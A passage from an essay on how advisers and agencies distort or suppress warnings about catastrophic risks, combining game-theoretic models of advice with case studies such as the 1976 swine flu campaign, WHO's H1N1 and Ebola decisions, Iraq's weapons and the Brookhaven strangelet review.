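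The result depends on the sponsor knowing the size of the bias. An honest centre that its sponsor wrongly considers alarmist would have the same trouble communicating an extreme warning. The result also depends on the sponsor reasoning correctly, whereas newspapers and voters may believe a figure without adjusting it for bias. A sponsor who believed the agency's inflated figures would make a smaller error here than a sceptical one, responding 0.05 too strongly almost every time, compared with the sceptic's error of 0.13.

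A sponsor can safely take this agency's reports at face value only because the agency mostly wants what the sponsor wants. A bureau like Niskanen's would want the largest possible response whatever the danger, so it would tell a credulous sponsor that every danger was a 1. An adviser whose wishes do not depend on the facts must be indifferent between all the messages he ever sends (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). If he always prefers more money, every message he sends must bring the same amount, so the sponsor learns nothing useful.

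The table's last column suggests that the sponsor should hand over the decision. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this is the better choice in Crawford and Sobel's model whenever the conflict of interest is small enough. His result would favour a centre that both assesses risks and responds to them, as in McCluskey's description of Posner's proposal. But the agency in this model knows the facts from the start, while a real centre would have to find them. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), Pei assumed that the adviser has to work to get information. The adviser then passes on everything he learns but studies the problem in less detail, presumably because there is little point in working out detail that the sponsor would not believe. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn about. An expert who makes the decision learns only what serves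 his own aims, whereas one who has to give advice may look for facts that are useful to both sides, since the sponsor will discount anything else. When he does, asking for advice works better than handing over the decision.

### Evidence that the sponsor can check

An astronomer who reports a dangerous asteroid can publish its orbit for others to check. Staff with this kind of evidence can withhold it but can't fabricate it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied this situation using a salesman who wants to sell as much of a product as possible and can conceal any of several facts about it, but can't misstate them. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

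Suppose an agency always wants the sponsor to think a danger is as high as possible, and has proof of the true level. If the sponsor took silence to mean an average danger of 0.5, an agency with proof of anything higher would show it. Silence would then mean a danger below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so an agency with proof of 0.3 would also speak up. The same reasoning repeats until silence means zero danger. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe the usual lesson that people have to disclose even bad news so that others do not suspect worse. For an alarmist agency, the bad news is that a danger is small, so a sponsor who hears nothing should be reassured.

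Like a salesman who cares only about his commission, an agency that cared only about money could still be a good source of checkable facts, even though its unsupported claims would be worthless.

Ministers don't have time to read everything. Milgrom considered a buyer in a similar position, who can take in only a few of the facts about a product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those he was shown. A minister who gets a one-page summary of five alarming findings from a hundred should likewise assume that the other ninety-five are no more alarming than the mildest of the five. That is sensible, but it leaves the minister unable to tell whether the rest are nearly as bad, completely harmless or somewhere in between.

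Milgrom's result on full disclosure also assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops this assumption. Sometimes the seller's tests are inconclusive, so a seller who knows that the product is poor can stay silent and pass for one who found nothing, and some information always stays hidden.

In the agency's case, suppose that half of all investigations prove the true level of danger, half produce nothing, and only the agency knows which has happened. The sponsor can no longer assume that silence means zero danger. If the sponsor responds to silence with *x*, the agency hides any proof of a danger below *x*. Silence then comes either from a failed investigation, where the average danger is 0.5, or from a hidden result, where the average is *x*/2. The sponsor's response matches the average danger across both cases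 only when *x* is 0.41. If the agency has proof that the danger is 0.05, it therefore hides the proof and the sponsor responds with 0.41. If nine investigations in ten succeeded, the response to silence would fall to 0.24.

Inconclusive research is normal for the dangers Posner had in mind. A centre could truthfully say that it had found no proof that some laboratory technique was safe, and outsiders would not know how hard it had looked. Much of the evidence on bioterrorism is secret, so a centre's claims about it are closer to cheap talk for everyone except a few officials with clearance.

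### Advisers who disagree with the sponsor

A neutral adviser may also put little effort into finding evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who has to work to find evidence, and whose effort the decision-maker can't observe. The adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it. The adviser and the decision-maker both want the response to fit the facts, but they start with different beliefs about what the facts probably are, and each knows the other disagrees.

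Suppose the sponsor expects the right response to be 0, on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and the adviser expects it to be 1. Each belief has a variance of 1, and a successful investigation gives a measurement with the same variance, so each of them would move halfway from their starting belief to the measurement. Without evidence, the sponsor chooses 0, and the adviser expects a squared error of 2, made up of 1 for uncertainty and 1 for what he sees as the sponsor's mistake. If both see the evidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 and the disagreement halves, which adds only 0.25 once squared, for a total of 0.75. The adviser therefore expects to gain 1.25 from finding the evidence. An adviser who agreed with the sponsor would expect to gain only 0.5, from the reduction in uncertainty.

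The extra 0.75 comes from the adviser's hope of persuading the sponsor. Che and Kartik found another incentive when only the adviser sees the evidence. If an alarmed adviser reports finding nothing, the sponsor will suspect him of hiding reassuring evidence and will respond even less than before. The adviser can avoid this only by having evidence to show, so he works even harder to find it.

The adviser will also hide some reassuring findings, but not all of them. He keeps quiet about mildly reassuring evidence because he still wants a larger response than the sponsor would choose after seeing it. If the evidence is strongly reassuring, it changes his mind too, so he shares it. A centre whose staff sincerely worry about asteroids would probably announce that a feared object was certain to miss, but might be slow to publish a modest reduction in the estimated risk.

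If the adviser's effort is fixed, the sponsor does best with an adviser who agrees with it. When the adviser has to work for the evidence, some disagreement is better than none. Che and Kartik proved this only for small disagreements, where the benefit of the adviser's extra effort outweighs the harm from the evidence the adviser hides. They did not show that a very alarmed adviser is better than a like-minded one.

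It also matters why the adviser wants a bigger response. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's beliefs but prefers more spending doesn't expect the evidence to support it. He hides as much evidence as an adviser who sincerely disagrees, but he lacks that adviser's extra reason to look for it, which is the hope of persuading the decision-maker. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small bias of this kind makes the decision-maker worse off, although a very large one can be useful. McCluskey's centre would be alarmed partly for this less useful kind of reason, because its survival depended on alarm.

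The two kinds of bias can also cancel out. In the example above, the sponsor could look for an adviser who thinks the danger is worse than the sponsor does, but who is so averse to spending that he wants 0.5 less than the facts seem to call for. Once they had seen the evidence, he and the sponsor would want the same response, so he would hide nothing. He would still expect to gain 0.75 from finding evidence, against 0.5 for the like-minded adviser. A frugal Treasury official who worries a lot about pandemics might be the ideal head for such a centre, though there may be few such people.

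Che and Kartik also argue against handing over the decision. An adviser who can choose the response himself has nobody to persuade, so he becomes complacent. In their model, the sponsor does best by keeping the decision and choosing an adviser who disagrees slightly. Dessein's result assumes that the adviser already has the information, so it fits a centre that keeps track of well-known facts better than one that searches for obscure dangers.

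A centre with several dangers to choose from can also recommend action on the wrong one. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who might prefer to do nothing. The adviser wants the best project chosen but gives no weight to what the decision-maker would gain by doing nothing. If doing nothing is moderately attractive, the adviser may recommend a project that is easier to sell, even when another would be better for both of them. A centre might push asteroid defence because legislators can picture an asteroid strike, even though its own staff think a less familiar hazard deserves the money.

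### Paying people to argue each side

The comparison with a defence lawyer is incomplete unless someone also argues the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why it can be cheaper to hire two people to argue opposite sides than to ask one person for a balanced report. In their model, the employer cannot see how hard anyone has looked for evidence and can base pay only on the resulting decision.

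Suppose a sponsor can raise spending on a danger, cut it or leave it alone. A single investigator can search for reasons to raise it, reasons to cut it, or both. Each search costs the investigator $1,000 in effort and has a one in four chance of success. If both succeed, the reasons cancel and spending stays the same. The sponsor pays the investigator a bonus when spending changes. One search gives a 25% chance of earning the bonus, and doing both raises it only to 37.5%, because a second discovery would cancel the first. The bonus must therefore be $8,000 for the extra 12.5 percentage points to justify the second search. The sponsor's expected cost is then $3,000.

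Two advocates could instead each earn a bonus only when their own side wins. When both search, each has an 18.75% chance of winning, so a bonus of about $5,300 is enough to persuade each to search, and the expected cost for both is $2,000. If searches succeeded half the time, no bonus would persuade a single investigator to do both searches, because the second would not raise the chance of a change. According to *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, hiring people who already favour one side is cheaper still.

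A centre that looked for reasons to worry could therefore be worth funding if another office looked for reasons not to. Governments have occasionally set rival teams of analysts against each other for much the same purpose. For some dangers, such as global warming, there are already people with a reason to argue that the risk is small. Hardly anyone has a reason to argue this about asteroids, except perhaps a budget office, and few budget offices have the expertise. The model also assumes that each side's evidence is real and that the sponsor can understand it. If nobody can check the experts' claims, hearing from two of them may not help a minister more than hearing from one.

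### Who would stay in the job

A government may not be able to hire neutral experts even if it wants them. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modelled a legislature that employs two types of official. Zealots care about policy, and slackers care only about their pay and effort. Becoming an expert takes effort, and the knowledge is worth much less in other jobs. Outside jobs also pay better later in a career, so slackers never become experts, and they leave when they can.

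Zealots will build expertise and stay in their posts if the legislature gives experts more freedom to shape policy, which zealots value and slackers don't. Secure jobs help too, since an official who might lose his post next year has less reason to spend years building expertise. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all", because no one in their model has a reason to become the disinterested expert it would most like to have.

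A legislature is better off without experts when policy involves little uncertainty or when the experts want something very different from what it wants. If it gives an expert complete freedom, policy always ends up where the expert wants it, so the legislature's loss is the gap between the expert's aims and its own. If it has no experts and gives officials no freedom, its loss is the average mistake it makes through ignorance. An expert with complete freedom is therefore worth having only when the gap in aims is smaller than the average mistake, though a legislature can often do better by giving experts limited freedom.

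This fits a catastrophic-risk centre fairly well. Few employers need someone who has spent ten years studying the spread of engineered smallpox, and the people willing to do that for a government salary are probably the ones who fear it. But a choice between zealots and nobody is too stark. The model rules out extra pay for expertise, which a government could offer if it could recognise an expert. It also assumes that all zealots lean the same way, but a centre could recruit some people worried about laboratory accidents and others worried about losing the research. And someone can love a subject without wanting any particular policy, as many astronomers presumably do.

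Che and Kartik would keep the decision away from the experts, while Gailmard and Patty would reward them with some control over it. A sponsor might resolve this conflict by letting the staff choose which dangers to study and keeping control of what to do about them. That would suit people who are mainly curious or who expect the evidence to prove them right, but it might not satisfy someone who had joined the centre to get a particular kind of research banned.

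### When an alarmed adviser is worth having

Comets are a good example of a danger that calls for an alarmed adviser. An adviser who dismissed them, as Posner did, would have little reason to look for the dark comets that Napier and his colleagues suspected. One who agreed with Napier would push for better telescopes, and other astronomers could check the findings. If a thorough search turned up almost nothing, even this adviser would probably change his mind. A government that kept control of the money would risk only the cost of a survey, which is small compared with the harm from a large impact.

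Bioterrorism is a less promising subject for an alarmed adviser. Parson's guesses about the odds differ by a factor of a hundred, and it is hard to think of an investigation that would narrow them much. If the evidence in Che and Kartik's model were so weak that each person moved only a tenth of the way towards it, the adviser's gain from finding it would fall from 1.25 to 0.29, and nine-tenths of the original disagreement would remain. He would have less reason to look and would hide more of what he found. His alarm could still be useful on narrower questions that he might be able to settle, such as whether a company will make a dangerous piece of DNA for a stranger. For the overall odds, the sponsor mainly needs good judgement about facts that people already have, and an adviser who starts from the sponsor's own beliefs has less reason to distort that judgement.

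Abrupt warming differs again, because thousands of scientists already study it and publish what they find. A government needs an adviser who will summarise that research accurately, and gains little from one who is eager to look for more evidence. An alarmed adviser who had to fit the summary on one page would be tempted to pick the worst results.

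## Blame for false alarms and for missed warnings

A risk centre can lose its reputation if it warns of a pandemic that never comes, because people will blame it for the waste and the worry, or if it fails to warn of one that does, because they will blame it for the deaths. Fear of blame for a false alarm makes officials slow to warn, while fear of blame for a missed warning makes them quick to do so. Both fears can affect officials who have no interest in a larger budget and no strong views about the danger.

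### When to warn

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and a missed warning causes a loss of *M*, while a correct warning or a correct silence causes none. If the probability of the event is *P*, the expected loss is (1 − *P*)*F* from warning and *PM* from staying silent. Warning has the lower expected loss when *PM* is greater than (1 − *P*)*F*, or equivalently when *P* is greater than the warning threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*).

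If a missed warning harms society 99 times as much as a false alarm, society should want a warning whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. But the officials who issue the warning, even if they estimate that probability perfectly, will weigh how much each mistake would hurt them. If they expect a missed warning to end their careers, they may treat it as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and they will warn at 0.1%. If a missed warning would hurt them only nine times as much as a false alarm, they will wait for 10%, and keep quiet about a 5% danger that society would want to hear about.

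For the rarest dangers, fear of blame probably encourages officials to stay silent. A false alarm about next winter's influenza is obvious by spring, when the person who raised it is still in office. A failure to warn of something that happens once in a thousand years will probably never embarrass anyone now working, and after human extinction nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. McCluskey's argument about budgets implies a motive to warn, so the two motives may partly offset each other. An office can also easily escape blame for a false alarm by leaving out the date, because nobody can disprove a warning that an engineered pandemic is possible in the coming decades.

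Even an agency with the right threshold will usually be wrong when it warns. Suppose a hazard strikes in one year out of 1,000, and the agency's methods raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it strikes and 1% of the years when it doesn't. Over 100,000 years there would be 100 disasters, 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, or about eleven false alarms for every true one. The probability of a disaster after an alarm would therefore be about 8%. If a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, society should want to hear every one of these alarms, but officials who wait for a probability of 10% would suppress them all. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that an agency inflates threats. To judge that, one also has to know what probability it had in mind and what it said.

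### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus normally found in pigs infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen men fell ill, one died, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under fifty had any immunity to it. Investigators found no human cases outside the camp except in people who had been near pigs. In March, David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

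The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the campaign because of an apparent link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports over 450 cases of the syndrome.

The next health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how the government had made the decision. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), traced how the danger officials described grew as word of it moved up through the government. Most of the experts on the CDC's advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none of them told the others. Three days after the committee met, Sencer wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of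 widespread swine flu. Two days later, David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans that year.

Many of those involved were thinking about blame. One CDC official recalled expecting public anger if a pandemic came and people could not get vaccinated, and charges of crying wolf if no pandemic came. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could "face the electorate later" and explain that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to spend money on. One of Ford's advisers thought Sencer's memorandum would leak if the president turned it down, and called it "a gun to our head".

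Money was a much weaker motive. The government's budget examiners suspected the CDC of inventing a crisis, but the same CDC official expected the campaign to bring the agency nothing "except trouble", because it would disrupt work on other diseases. Some experts did have causes to promote. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, predicted a pandemic in the *New York Times* just as the CDC identified the virus, and others wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine.

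Nobody needed to exaggerate the risk to make a case for paying for the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic, a tenth of the American deaths in 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the program would have saved an expected 1,000 lives, at less than $500,000 each. Posner valued a life at $2 million even after lowering his figure. The side effects hardly change this calculation, since Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death for every two million people vaccinated, or about a hundred deaths if the whole population had been vaccinated.

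Sencer had combined two decisions that needed different thresholds. The manufacturers had to start making vaccine at once, before they lost their supply of fertilised eggs, and starting by mistake would waste only money. Injecting people could wait, and a mistake there would make some of them ill and damage the CDC's reputation. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. The CDC's staff had already rejected stockpiling, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and influenza could cross a city in that time.

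In the book's last chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made the injections depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have vaccinated people within two months of such a trigger. That might have been too slow for a virus as deadly as the 1918 one. Still, a trigger would have given Ford a reason to reconsider as the months passed without another case. He had no such reason, because Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to put a number on the danger. They told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so the absence of new cases could not change their advice.

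The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Almost thirty years later Sencer and Millar conceded that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate, but still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

### The World Health Organization in 2009 and 2014

Fineberg had to judge a similar alarm a generation later. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, also related to viruses found in pigs, spread from Mexico. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that rich countries later had to dispose of surplus doses while poorer ones were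 still waiting for theirs.

Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, investigated the handling of the H1N1 pandemic for the Council of Europe, an organisation of 47 countries. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), he concluded that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger and that governments had wasted large sums. He suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. He opened his memorandum with a remark by the epidemiologist Philip Alcabes that people who study influenza for a living must keep persuading their funders that a plague is coming. This is McCluskey's point applied to scientists. The council's assembly adopted a resolution along the same lines, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2010).

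Fineberg chaired the committee that carried out WHO's own review. Its report, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence. It also pointed out that WHO had delayed its declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which would have made little sense if WHO had wanted to help drug companies. The early evidence had been frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range turned out to be about five times too high.

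The committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and criticised WHO at length, even though WHO's own director-general had proposed the review. WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret for more than a year, although five of them had declared possible conflicts of interest. One page on its website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", while the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. WHO then changed the wording without notice, which looked like an attempt to hide something. Flynn had good reason to complain about the secrecy, but he inferred industry influence mostly from it, and the committee's evidence on this point is better.

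Whether the declaration was a false alarm depends on the definition of a pandemic. The warning was correct by the official definition, because a new virus did spread around the world, but anyone who had read the website would have expected a disaster. WHO could have avoided much of the argument by publishing an estimate of severity alongside its statement about spread, though the committee accepted that severity is hard to measure early on.

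Criticism over H1N1 seems to have affected WHO's next big decision. Ebola broke out in West Africa at the end of 2013, and WHO did not declare an emergency until August 2014. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO had commissioned, found "significant and unjustifiable delays". In its account of the panel's report, the Canadian Medical Association Journal wrote that the scale of the epidemic had been clear by May or June and that WHO was still smarting from being called alarmist over H1N1. A second panel, of 19 specialists, saw internal memos that, according to the New Zealand Herald, showed WHO officials feared criticism if Ebola turned out to be mild, as H1N1 had. In the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's announcement *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms*, the second panel's co-chair, Ashish Jha, called the delay the "most egregious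 failure" of the response.

More than 11,000 people died, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved. In the memos, officials also argued for waiting because a declaration would upset African governments. Even so, the memos are rare written evidence of officials raising their threshold because of blame for an earlier false alarm, and the world badly needed the warning they delayed.

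### Iraq's weapons

Before the Iraq crisis of 2002, American intelligence agencies had already failed once to warn about Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone had thought. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to explain the agencies' second failure on Iraq, and its *Case Study* found that the discovery had strongly influenced their work on the country from then on.

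In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, possessed biological weapons and was making chemical ones, with a stockpile of perhaps 500 tons. American forces invaded the following March. Investigators then found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, and no significant stockpiles of the other weapons. The WMD Commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

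The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record of deception, but faulted analysts for letting that suspicion grow until they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had shown to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, and so treated even evidence against their theory as support for it.

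The analysts working on Iraq raised their estimate of the probability and did not tell policymakers how little evidence they had. This is different from having a low warning threshold, because an analyst who is afraid of missing something can warn about a 5% chance and say that it is only 5%.

A lesson learned in 1991 is at most part of the explanation, because for most of the 1990s the same agencies judged that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the agencies' unclassified assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002 and then suddenly changed, which suggests pressure from a government that wanted a war. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) blamed the administration for withholding and manipulating information that would have weakened its case. The WMD Commission found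 no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. A Senate committee blamed "groupthink" at the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

The commission relied partly on analysts' assurances that they had not changed their conclusions under pressure. People rarely admit to doing that, and may not notice when they do. But the attacks of September 2001, a much more recent missed warning than the one about Iraq, could have changed the analysts' standards without anyone pressuring them. The government's wish for a war and the agencies' fear of another surprise grew at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

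Fear of missing a threat does less harm when the response is modest. A 10% chance of hidden weapons is a good reason to send inspectors, who can come home if they find nothing. A mistaken invasion does far more harm, so invading requires a far higher probability. In 2002, as in 1976, officials justified a drastic precaution with evidence that was only good enough for a modest one.

### The colour-coded alerts

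In March 2002 the American government introduced a five-colour public scale of terrorism alerts, from green for low risk to red for severe. It never used the two lowest levels, green and blue. The national level moved between yellow and orange until January 2004 and then stayed at yellow. The only red alert covered flights from Britain for a few days in August 2006, after British police arrested a group plotting to blow up airliners. Air travel then remained at orange until the government abolished the scale in 2011.

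The threshold formula explains why officials rarely lowered the colour-coded alert level. An official who lowered it a week before an attack would never be forgiven. Leaving it unchanged did the official almost no harm, since travellers bore the inconvenience and cities paid for the extra police. As *F* falls to zero, so does the threshold, and the official warns all the time, so people learn nothing from the warning.

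The department in charge did not always want to raise the alert level. Tom Ridge, its first secretary, said after leaving office that he and his staff had often been the least inclined to raise it, and that others in the administration had insisted on doing so on thin evidence. His department also had to deal with cities that complained about the cost, which may have made false alarms worse for him than for his colleagues.

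Nobody can count how many of the alerts were false, because they seldom predicted a particular event and extra guards may have deterred some attackers. A task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 found that much of the public had lost confidence in it. Under the system that replaced it, each alert has an expiry date, so an official has to justify extending an alert, whereas under the old scale someone had to take the risk of ending one.

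### Whether people stop listening

Posner thought that people stop paying attention after enough false prophecies. Tornado warnings are a better test of this than terrorism warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared the harm done by tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different rates of false alarms. Similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, as would be expected if false alarms make people complacent. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

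*Cry Wolf Effect?*, which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, is more reassuring. People there thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses about the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

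I would not treat these results as equals.

The figures for deaths and injuries come from real storms, while the surveys depend on what people remember or say about themselves. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully allow for, such as the quality of housing. The findings may also be compatible, because people can become slower to take shelter without knowing their county's false-alarm rate. Other survey data fit that explanation, since a county's actual rate predicted how people behaved but not what they believed the rate to be.

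If false alarms do reduce trust, the threshold for warning should be higher. Suppose a false alarm costs society 1, a missed warning costs it 99, and each false alarm makes the next true warning 1% less effective. That adds about 1 to the cost of a false alarm, so the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. Society would still want many warnings that turn out to be false.

The tornado results may not apply to a centre for catastrophic risk, which would issue far fewer warnings than a weather office and get far more attention for each one. The Ebola delay suggests that officials who raise a false alarm may become afraid to issue another warning, even if the public is still willing to listen.

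### How well officials judge uncertainty

A threshold is useful only if the people applying it can estimate probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, reports the largest test of this ability among security officials. (He is not the Benjamin Friedman who wrote about threat inflation.) He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, about three-quarters of them military officers, at four colleges for senior staff. They made 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

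The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements that they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements that they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty either way, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Results were similar when they used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, and they were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements about facts.

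Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.250. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

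Training helped a little. Friedman gave 689 officials, chosen at random, an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes to read. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not see it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. They would still have done better by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

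In another experiment, Friedman reversed the wording of 280 questions. For example, he asked some officials how likely it was that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across all the questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it was over 100% for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

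Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives. A false positive here is any false statement that an official believes, including a wrong prediction of a ceasefire, so the bias can raise or lower the estimated danger depending on the question. Asking whether Iraq is building a nuclear weapon would tend to raise it, and asking whether Iraq has given up would tend to lower it. Friedman suggests that the bias may contribute to threat inflation, which is plausible for any office whose sponsor always asks whether something is dangerous. In his data, the wording has a modest effect, about five percentage points for each version of a question.

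He advises officials to move their estimates towards the middle, so that something they consider unlikely gets a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits his survey, in which a large share of the statements were true. It would be very bad advice about asteroids, because the chance of a catastrophic impact in any year is tiny.

The survey also measured quick guesses for which nobody would be blamed, and official forecasts can look quite different. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were underconfident, in that events the analysts called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Smaller studies of American analysts gave mixed results. The Canadian analysts may just have been more careful, or colleagues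 may have corrected their drafts. But some scholars think intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks in their judgements, and an analyst who fears blame has a good reason to avoid sounding sure.

For everyday questions, that kind of caution makes a forecast less useful but doesn't bias it in any particular direction. For very rare events, it exaggerates the danger. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.1% and a nervous analyst reports 2% to avoid ruling anything out, the estimate is twenty times too high and above the 1% threshold at which society would want a warning.

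## Pressures to report that there is no risk

An analyst who fears blame may refuse to call any danger negligible. But scientists who want an experiment to go ahead are tempted to report that it carries no risk, and officials are tempted to do the same when their minister has already announced that there is no danger. The particle-accelerator accident, one of the four catastrophes Posner studied closely, is a well-documented example of a danger assessed by people who hoped the work would continue.

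### The strangelet question at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the public alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*, where readers had asked whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not, but he volunteered another danger, which he thought implausible. The collider might produce particles called strangelets, and a strangelet might convert the matter around it, like the fictional ice-nine that freezes the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*.

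Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and nobody has observed one. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how one might do harm. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. Once it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might keep growing until the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus.

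Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the danger. In August 1999, during the review, Jaffe told MIT's student newspaper that a director faced with an "absurd" safety question had to take it seriously, because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation. By the end of September the panel had concluded that a catastrophe was firmly excluded and that there was no reason to delay.

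Posner observed that each member of the panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted its results for his own theories. Dar and his colleagues, who were just as reassuring, wrote from CERN, a European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment. Such interests would have been hard to avoid altogether. Jaffe had been publishing on strange matter since 1984, so he was an obvious person to ask and also had a lot to learn from the collider.

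### What the Moon's survival proves

Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, with no atmosphere to stop them. The resulting collisions are similar to those in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter by now.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the panel's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, uses the Moon's survival to put a bound on the risk. After allowing for strangelets that would break up in the lunar soil, the panel counted the equivalent of about 20,000 trillion collisions on the Moon between iron nuclei at the collider's energy. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were much above 1 in 20,000 trillion per collision, the Moon would probably be gone. The collider would produce about 200 billion collisions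 in its planned ten years, which gives a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 for the whole run.

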